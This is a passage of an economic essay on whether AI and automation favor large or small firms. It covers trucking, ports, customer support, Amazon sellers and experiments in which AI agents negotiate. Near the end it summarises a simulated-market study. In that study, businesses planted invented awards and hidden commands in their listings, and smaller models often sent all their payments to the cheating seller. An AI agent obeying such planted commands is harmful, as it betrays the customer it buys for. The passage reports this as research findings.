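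*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measures AI investment at listed American companies between 2010 and 2018 by using résumés to count their AI specialists. A company whose share of these specialists grew by one standard deviation more than another's (a typical difference between companies) had roughly 20% more sales growth over the eight years, and almost as much extra growth in staff. The gains went mainly to companies that were already large, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated.

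A company that is growing anyway might hire more AI specialists, so Babina and colleagues used an instrumental variable, as the robot studies did. Their instrument was based on companies' long-standing recruitment from universities that happened to be strong in AI, which made specialists easier to find. The link between AI hiring and growth remained, and the growth came mostly from new products rather than lower costs.

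I wouldn't apply this finding directly to agents. Before 2018, a company that wanted AI had to hire scarce specialists and train models on its own data, both of which favored large firms. A small accounting firm can now rent a much better model by the month.

No comparably strong test of generative AI has yet settled the question. The closest evidence is a set of regressions in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which found that American firms using AI in more functions performed better commercially and were more likely to have cut jobs because of AI. Both findings are correlations, and good management might explain both a firm's performance and its use of AI. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, also found higher labor productivity where more firms used AI. If AI caused the higher productivity, small firms could be at a disadvantage, because the study found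 that they lagged in adopting AI in every country.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, found much smaller effects. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%. Changes that small would not reorganize an industry, though the executives' forecasts could be wrong. AI use was higher at more productive firms, which could help leaders pull ahead, and at younger firms, which could help newcomers catch up.

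### Buying small firms to automate them

Some investors are betting that one owner can automate many small service firms better than the firms could themselves. Crete Professionals Alliance, backed by the investment firm Thrive Capital, owned stakes in more than 20 American accounting firms by mid-2025, with combined yearly revenue of about $300 million. It planned to spend $500 million on more purchases over two years. General Catalyst set aside $1.5 billion for the same approach in several industries. One of its companies, Titan, runs IT support for other businesses and reported that its software could automate 38% of typical IT support tasks.

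The argument for this approach is that a local firm may lack the money or skill to connect agents to its records, while an owner of 50 similar firms can develop the connection once. But the investment can also be profitable without any automation, because buyers often pay more per dollar of profit for a large company than for a small one. Suppose an investor pays six times annual profit for 20 firms that each earn $500,000 a year, a total of $60 million. If the combined company sells for ten times its profit, or $100 million, the investor makes $40 million. If agents also raised profit by 30%, the investor would make another $30 million.

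A successful sale would therefore be weak evidence that AI favors large firms. The public figures mostly cover money raised and firms bought. To judge the bet, we would want to compare changes in profit and revenue per employee at the purchased firms with changes at similar firms that stayed independent.

These purchases have barely changed national concentration. Americans spend well over $100 billion a year on accounting services, so $300 million is less than 0.3% of the market and adds less than a tenth of a point to the HHI. If the next $500 million were spent on firms priced at about one year's revenue, the share would still be under 1%. The effect could be much larger locally. If one investor buys two of a town's five equal-sized firms, the local HHI rises by 800 points.

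### Firms with few employees or none

AI might also let one person do work that used to need a staff. The American survey can't show much of this, because it covers only firms with employees, and roughly 30 million American businesses have none. Their sales average under $60,000 a year, and many of their owners drive, clean or do odd jobs.

There are some signs of new firms forming around AI. Allen cites research that found AI-related business formation jumped in the United States in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. In Canada, 21.7% of firms no more than two years old used AI, compared with 15.0% of those over 20 years old. More than half of the young firms using AI, and 15% of the old ones, had automated some of their marketing, which a new firm might otherwise hire somebody to do.

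The share of startups with a single founder also rose, from about 24% in 2019 to 36% in the first half of 2025, according to Carta, which manages ownership records for startups. Much of that rise may have nothing to do with AI, since the share was already growing before ChatGPT. A founder who starts alone may also hire people later.

Even a large number of one-person firms would barely change the HHI. Suppose 100,000 people each start a firm that sells $100,000 a year. Together they would sell $10 billion a year, less than Teleperformance, the largest customer support outsourcer. The number of firms would rise sharply, but the leaders' share of sales would hardly change.

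Larger companies may also buy successful small firms. Base44, which makes a tool for building software by describing it, had fewer than ten employees when the website company Wix bought it for $80 million in June 2025, about six months after its launch. AI probably helped so few people build a valuable product, but that product now belongs to a company with thousands of employees.

### Customer support as a worked case

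Customer support is one of the first services in which AI agents competed with large suppliers of labor. Many companies pay outsourcing firms to answer their customers' calls and messages. One of these firms, Teleperformance, had revenue of about €10.3 billion in 2024 and nearly 500,000 employees. A company can now instead buy an AI agent from a specialist such as Sierra or Decagon, get one from a software firm it already uses, or build its own.

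Suppose a person costs $5 to handle each contact. An AI agent resolves 60 of every 100 contacts and costs $1 for each one it resolves. The other 40 are harder and cost $6 each for a person to handle. The bill for 100 contacts falls from $500 to $300, so the company saves $2 a contact. If connecting and maintaining the agent costs $50,000 a year, it breaks even at 25,000 contacts, or about 100 per working day. A mid-sized online shop could reach that volume, but a hairdresser couldn't.

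In this example, the client's spending on the outsourcing firm's people falls from $500 to $240. The firm can lower its price, find more clients or start selling the agent. Being large helps it sell the agent, because it already knows the clients and can supply people for the contacts that the agent can't resolve.

Large outsourcers had not collapsed by the end of 2025. Revenue at Concentrix, the second largest, grew roughly 2% to about $9.8 billion in its 2025 financial year. Sellers of AI agents were still much smaller. Sierra announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, about 1% of Concentrix's revenue. Two months earlier, investors had valued Sierra at $10 billion, about three times Concentrix's stock market value. Investors clearly expected business to move to companies like Sierra, but the valuation is not evidence that it had.

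The companies that relied on their own agents had mixed results. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that agents had helped cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, though some of those staff moved to other jobs. Salesforce sells those agents, so Benioff had a reason to make the number sound impressive. Klarna, a payments company, reported in early 2024 that its assistant was doing the work of 700 people, but in 2025 its chief executive said that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 support jobs after introducing a voice agent, but reversed the plan in August 2025.

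These are all large companies. Klarna's support staff mostly worked for outsourcers, so its assistant moved work from one set of large firms to another. If this continues, outsourcing might shrink without becoming less concentrated. Concentration in the market for AI agents depends on how many suppliers can keep up with the model developers. Among buyers of support, small shops could see the largest improvement in quality, since they may never have been able to pay someone to answer messages at night.

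### Causes that are hard to separate

Several other things changed at about the same time as AI. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by 1.75 percentage points between September 2024 and December 2025, which makes it cheaper to borrow to buy small firms. If an investor's own rate fell by as much, borrowing half of the $60 million purchase price in the earlier example would save it $525,000 a year in interest, more than the profit of one of the 20 firms.

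The effects of merger policy are also hard to separate from those of AI, though merger policy probably matters more for the outsourcers than for the accounting firms. The 2023 US merger guidelines allow the agencies to judge a series of small purchases together. But buyers generally don't have to report a purchase below about $130 million, and most local accounting firms cost far less than that. The two largest support outsourcers made their biggest recent purchases in 2023, when Teleperformance agreed to buy Majorel and Concentrix agreed to buy Webhelp. Those deals came too early for working AI agents to have been the main reason.

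Investors were buying professional firms before generative AI. Private equity firms have bought dental and veterinary practices for many years, and they began buying American accounting firms on a large scale in 2021, partly because many owners were close to retirement. A rise in purchases of accounting and IT support firms would be weak evidence that AI is behind the buying if purchases of veterinary practices rose just as fast. A lasting difference between the two would be better evidence, because agents can do much less of a vet's work.

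## Who keeps the savings: bargaining between suppliers, operators, workers and customers

Automation can move a lot of money between groups without changing the size of any firm. When a machine does a job for less than a person would, the saving can go to the machine's supplier, the operator that runs it, the operator's customers, or the workers who remain. The split depends mostly on what alternatives each side has to dealing with the others.

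### The supplier's share

Let *c* be the supplier's cost of providing a mile of driving, and *w* the cost of a human driver for the same mile. The price falls somewhere between the two, and we can write it as

$$p = c + b\,(w - c)$$

Here *b* is the supplier's bargaining weight, the share of the saving that it keeps. If *b* is 0, the supplier only covers its cost. If *b* is 1, the operator pays as much for the driving system as it would for a driver and gains nothing.

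Aurora gives a target price of 85 cents a mile and a driver cost of about $1. Aurora doesn't publish *c*, so suppose *c* is 35 cents. Then *b* is 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77, and Aurora keeps 50 of the 65 cents saved on each mile. Changing this guess has a fairly modest effect on *b*, which would be 0.81 if *c* were 20 cents and 0.63 if it were 60 cents. If the carrier also saves 11 cents a mile by running the tractor further, as in the earlier example, the human alternative effectively costs $1.11 and *b* falls to 0.66.

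A supplier with a high *b* may still not make a profit, because *c* leaves out development costs. In the earlier example, development cost 50 cents a mile with 10,000 trucks, which would use up a young supplier's whole share. At the same price, an established supplier with 100,000 trucks would make $9 billion a year.

### A second supplier, and competition among carriers

Suppose a rival offers an equally good driving system for 50 cents a mile. The carrier's best alternative is then the rival's system rather than a driver, so 50 cents replaces $1 in the formula. With the same *b*, the price falls from 85 cents to 47. But the rival needs trucks to sell, and Volvo's driverless trucks don't count as a second source because they use Aurora's system.

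The carrier may not keep its part either. Suppose a truck with a driver costs $2.00 a mile in total. While driverless trucks can haul only a small share of a route's freight, carriers with drivers still set the rate at $2.00, and a carrier with driverless trucks keeps its 15 cents. Once there are enough driverless trucks for all the freight, carriers undercut one another until the rate reaches $1.85, and shippers get the 15 cents.

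| Situation on a route | Supplier keeps | Carriers keep | Shippers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, few driverless trucks | 50¢ | 15¢ | nothing |
| One supplier, plenty of trucks | 50¢ | nothing | 15¢ |
| Two suppliers, plenty of trucks | 12¢ | nothing | 53¢ |

The last two rows require several carriers to compete on the route, but not thousands. Ten large fleets would probably pass on the savings, while a fleet with no rivals on a route could keep them.

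Shippers do best in the last row, but their advantage may be temporary. At 12 cents a mile, each supplier needs more than 40,000 trucks to recover $1 billion a year. If two suppliers compete on price before both reach that size, one may go out of business, and the price could rise again.

### Dockworkers and the threat to strike

Workers can claim part of the saving if they can stop the work. Automation weakens the threat of a strike, because driverless yard cranes keep stacking containers. But the remaining workers may be harder to do without. Suppose a terminal replaces 400 dockworkers with 60 people who run the quay cranes, the control room and the repair shop. If those 60 walk out and no ship can unload, the terminal loses as much as it would have in a strike by all 400, and the union has to support only 60 strikers.

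That advantage disappears if the employer can train managers to fill in or can move the control room elsewhere, even overseas. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines.

The biggest recent test was on the American East and Gulf Coasts, where the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days in October 2024. The union and employers extended their old contract twice while they negotiated, and signed a new one on March 11, 2025, according to Federal Maritime Commission records. The new contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports from Boston to Texas and raises pay by 62% over six years, or about 8% a year, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. It runs until September 30, 2030.

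A raise that large makes a crane without a driver more attractive, since it increases *w*. The union therefore needed limits on automation as well. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* lists the main ones:

- Each yard gantry crane needs at least one union worker, who may run it remotely if they oversee the complete handling of the container.
- Nobody may operate a ship-to-shore crane by remote control.
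- Automation and AI may not do clerical work.

The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, also agreed to keep the 2018 contract's terms in force, according to its *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025). Those terms already ruled out fully automated terminals.

The union's announcement, ILA's *International Longshoremen's Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year*, overstates the contract's protections when it claims "full protection against automation". Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that semi-automated cranes will still need less labor than conventional ones, even with the added job per crane. In New Jersey the new jobs are in maintenance. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has. Employers can keep automating yards, and workers get a share of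 the gain through wages, guaranteed jobs and container royalties, which are payments tied to the cargo that passes through the ports. Schuler (2025), in *Done Deal*, reports that workers receive those royalties in full under the new contract.

The staffing rule also reduces the advantage of size. If every crane needs its own worker, a larger terminal can't pool its control room staff, so a terminal with 50 cranes saves no more per crane than one with 10. The ban on remotely operated quay cranes means that the workers who can hold up a ship stay on the dock, where they are hard to replace.

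Strikes still seem to hurt operators that have automated. HHLA lost traffic in Hamburg because of strikes, though most of the damage may have been at its conventional sites.

### Truck drivers and the California rules

Long-haul truck drivers have much less power to stop work. If the drivers at one carrier strike, shippers can send the freight with another, and few long-haul full-load drivers belong to a union. Their best chance of getting a share of the savings, or at least of delaying automation, is through regulators and courts.

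California was the last state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions objected (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). On April 28, 2026, the state lifted its ban on testing autonomous vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds. On August 5, the Teamsters union petitioned a court in Alameda County to repeal the new rules. The union's mainly procedural argument is that the Department of Motor Vehicles did not properly study and publish the economic impact or weigh the risk to other road users (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

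A few days later the department gave Aurora and Kodiak the first test permits. The petition was still pending in mid-August, when Kodiak had a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its Mountain View office. The state's next governor, who takes office in January 2027, may have to decide how hard to defend the rules.

The union calls the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. That number looks high, since Ptaszynska estimated 200,000 to 900,000 jobs for the whole country.

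The permits require a safety driver at the wheel. In the formula, a safety driver adds roughly $1 to the supplier's 35 cents, so automation costs more than the driver it would replace and there is no saving to divide. Making this requirement permanent would be worth more to drivers than any contract they could negotiate. The lawsuit may not achieve that, because even if the court agrees that the department skipped a step, the department could probably do the study and adopt the same rules again. In the meantime, a load from Phoenix to Los Angeles needs a driver for the California miles, which keeps work for local drivers and small carriers.

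### Sellers on Amazon

Small firms that buy an automated service instead of running machines can struggle to bargain with the provider. Online sellers that use Amazon's warehouses are the clearest case, because many also depend on Amazon for customers. In September 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon, alleging that it in effect makes sellers use its warehouses to qualify for Prime, its fast-delivery program, and that its fees take close to half of a typical seller's revenue. Those fees include commissions and advertising, so they don't show what sellers pay for warehousing alone. Amazon denies breaking the law, and the judge scheduled a trial for February 2027. In the European Union, Amazon agreed in 2022 to let Prime sellers choose their own carriers.

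Sellers can't simply compare Amazon's fee with an independent warehouse's, because they can lose orders without the Prime label. In an invented example, a seller makes $10 on each order before storage and shipping. An independent warehouse charges $6 an order, but without Prime the seller would lose 30 of every 100 orders and make 70 × $4 = $280. Amazon could charge up to $7.20 an order and still leave the seller with $280 on 100 orders.

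Suppose robots cut Amazon's cost from $5 to $4 an order. The seller would still pay at most $7.20. If Amazon has the same bargaining weight as Aurora did above, its fee falls from $6.69 to $6.46, so the seller gets 23 cents of the dollar saved. The seller gains more if the independent warehouse rents robots and cuts its price to $5, even if the seller stays with Amazon. That price cut lowers the most Amazon can charge to $6.50 and its likely fee to $5.92.

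AI agents might weaken Amazon's hold on customers. If a shopper's agent searches every store at once, a seller loses less by leaving Amazon. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users. That depends on the platforms giving the agents access.

### Carriers tied to one driving system

A carrier that subscribes to a driving system has more bargaining power before it buys the trucks than after. Suppose a rival supplier charges 50 cents a mile, but switching means fitting $90,000 of new sensors to a tractor with 400,000 miles left. The sensors add 22.5 cents to the cost of each remaining mile, so the current supplier can charge up to 72.5 cents before switching would save the carrier money.

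The carrier could go back to drivers if its trucks still have cabs, but once few people can drive them, the driver wage *w* rises, and the supplier can raise its price too. In the first years both are more likely to fall, because displaced drivers will accept lower pay.

A contract that fixes the price for the life of the truck would remove most of this risk. A carrier ordering 500 trucks can insist on such a contract, but the owner of a single truck will probably have to accept the standard terms or rent from a leasing company.

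### Service firms and the model developers

Service firms that use AI agents depend on the few companies that train the models. In the insurance office from the earlier example, a person handles a claim for $20, and checking an agent's work costs $6 a claim. If only one developer sold a good enough model, it could charge up to $14 a claim before the office went back to people.

The usual alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can run because its developer publishes the trained model. Suppose several hosting companies offer one for $1 a claim, but it makes more mistakes, which raises the cost of checking to $7.50 a claim. The office would pay the leading developer at most $2.50 a claim, because above that the open model is cheaper overall. The open model cuts the highest price the leading developer can charge from $14 to $2.50, even if no office uses it.

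This protection depends on how good the open models are. By late 2026 the best of them, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the leading closed models. That gap probably matters little for routine claims, but firms might find it worth paying a lot for the better model when a small difference in skill decides a lawsuit or a large sale. The protection would also weaken over time if developers stopped publishing their best models. But nobody can withdraw a model that firms have already downloaded, so a firm that builds on one is safer than Kiva's customers were when Amazon bought the company.

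Prices have fallen sharply for users. Stanford University's AI Index found that the cost of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. But the newest models cost far more than 7 cents, and an agent working on a long task uses many more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so a firm's bill can rise even as the price for a given level of quality falls.

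Companies such as Harvey and Sierra can switch between AI developers on their customers' behalf, which puts some pressure on the developers' prices. But a customer may then come to depend on the intermediary, which holds the firm's procedures and records. If every insurance office can rent the same agents, competition will push the price of handling a claim down towards the new cost, and most of the saving will go to the insurers and their policyholders.

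### When agents do the bargaining

So far *b* has been a fixed number, but firms are starting to let AI agents negotiate for them. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). These contracts used to be too small to be worth a negotiator's time. If stronger agents get better terms, *b* might depend on who can afford the better model.

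The most realistic experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), used real goods. Sixty-nine of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend, told its AI model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled in an internal chat without human help. Anthropic ran the market four times at once. In two runs, all the agents used Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Participants carried out the deals from only one run, in which everyone had Opus. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

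People represented by Haiku did worse than people represented by Opus. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Haiku users also made about two fewer deals each. Most of them didn't notice the disadvantage, and they rated their deals just as fair as Opus users rated theirs. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results from the Haiku run.

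In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure the cost of a weak agent, they compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one of them. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how strong demand was, the seller didn't, and they bargained over both the quantity and the payment.

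| Experiment | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | What the weaker agent cost its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | sold for $2.68 less and paid $2.45 more, on a mean price of $20 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and small Qwen models | DeepSeek-R1 | sold for 7% to 14% less and paid 1% to 2% more |
| Liang and Xu | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | as a buyer, got 35.2% of the gain instead of 37.9% |

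The middle row may understate the harm to sellers. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss as lower profit, but the figures compare average sale prices. The average loss in the study was 9.5% of the sale price, which would be nearly half the profit of a seller with a 20% margin. The averages mostly reflect houses, since the typical payment was about $1.4 million. The models are now old, so the gap between current ones could be larger or smaller.

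In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A small firm could afford a simple program that checks each contract for a loss before signing, which would prevent most of that damage.

### Better models don't always win

Liang and Xu found that the choice of provider could matter more than the strength of the model. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept 27% of the gain when it sold to the best models of other companies, while Google's Gemini kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Apart from being able to pay for a test, a larger company has no obvious advantage in choosing between providers.

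The patience written into the agents' instructions had the strongest influence on the division, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment produced. In standard bargaining theory, the side that can wait more easily gets more, which usually favors a large company over a small one that needs the sale this month. An agent's patience is a setting, so in principle a small firm could make its agent as patient as Walmart's. However, both agents in the experiment were told how patient each side was. A real buyer might not believe a small supplier that claims it can wait, and might look up its finances.

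How well people instruct their agents may also matter. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, people wrote instructions for agents that bargained on their behalf. Results varied between people at least as much as when they bargained directly, partly because some were better at telling an agent what they wanted. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. The two results may be compatible, because the instructions in Project Deal came from a short interview with Claude, which would hide differences in how well people write them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) also suggests that aggression doesn't help. In the large competition between agents that it describes, warmth was associated with reaching deals and dominance with deadlock.

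Some language models hardly respond to bargaining power. In the simulated house sales of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), one side had a weak position, such as a buyer with a growing family and no other house in view. Some models kept settling at about $225,000 whichever side was weaker. An agent like that would protect a desperate seller, but it would not help a carrier use the advantage of having a second supplier available.

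AI agents may also do worse when they bargain with people. People tend to be less generous towards AI players in experimental games, according to *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), though they may respond better when they know that a human benefits from the agent's earnings. A small supplier whose agent writes to a human buyer might therefore benefit from saying whom the agent represents.

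### Speed and manipulation in a simulated market

In a market with many sellers, getting the customer's attention can matter more than haggling. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 invented restaurants and contractors, each represented by an AI agent. A customer's agent searched for businesses that met the customer's requirements, exchanged messages with them and paid for one of their offers.

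Depending on the model, the agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third, which the researchers describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly. Even GPT-4.1, the most open to later offers, chose the first contractor's offer 4.5 times as often as the third. The researchers tested the effect of position in the search results with three identical businesses. If they tested response order the same way, the agents lost nothing by taking the first offer and might wait longer when the offers differ.

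An advantage for businesses that reply quickly wouldn't necessarily favor large firms, because a restaurant with one owner can run an agent that answers in seconds. The advantage would hurt a business that still answers its own messages in the evening, however good its prices are.

When agents got 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A small business far down a long list may never get a message, and may have to pay for a better place, as many Amazon sellers do now.

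The manipulation tests give small firms more reason to worry. Some businesses added invented awards or hidden commands to their descriptions. The strongest models mostly ignored these tricks, but smaller and older ones, including the small open-weight models GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the cheating business. A cheap open model is therefore a weaker alternative in purchasing than in routine office work. Larger open models may do better, since the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best negotiators in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

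*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists remedies that others have proposed for the gap between strong and weak agents, such as giving everyone a basic agent or using certificates that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Certificates might backfire for small firms, because a large buyer could refuse to deal with anyone whose agent was less capable than its own.

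The cost of the model itself shouldn't keep small firms out. In Project Deal, using the better model to negotiate was worth about $2.50 an item, probably far more than the extra computing cost, but that gain came at the other side's expense. If both sides pay for the better model, prices return to about where they started, and the model's developer collects a fee from each.
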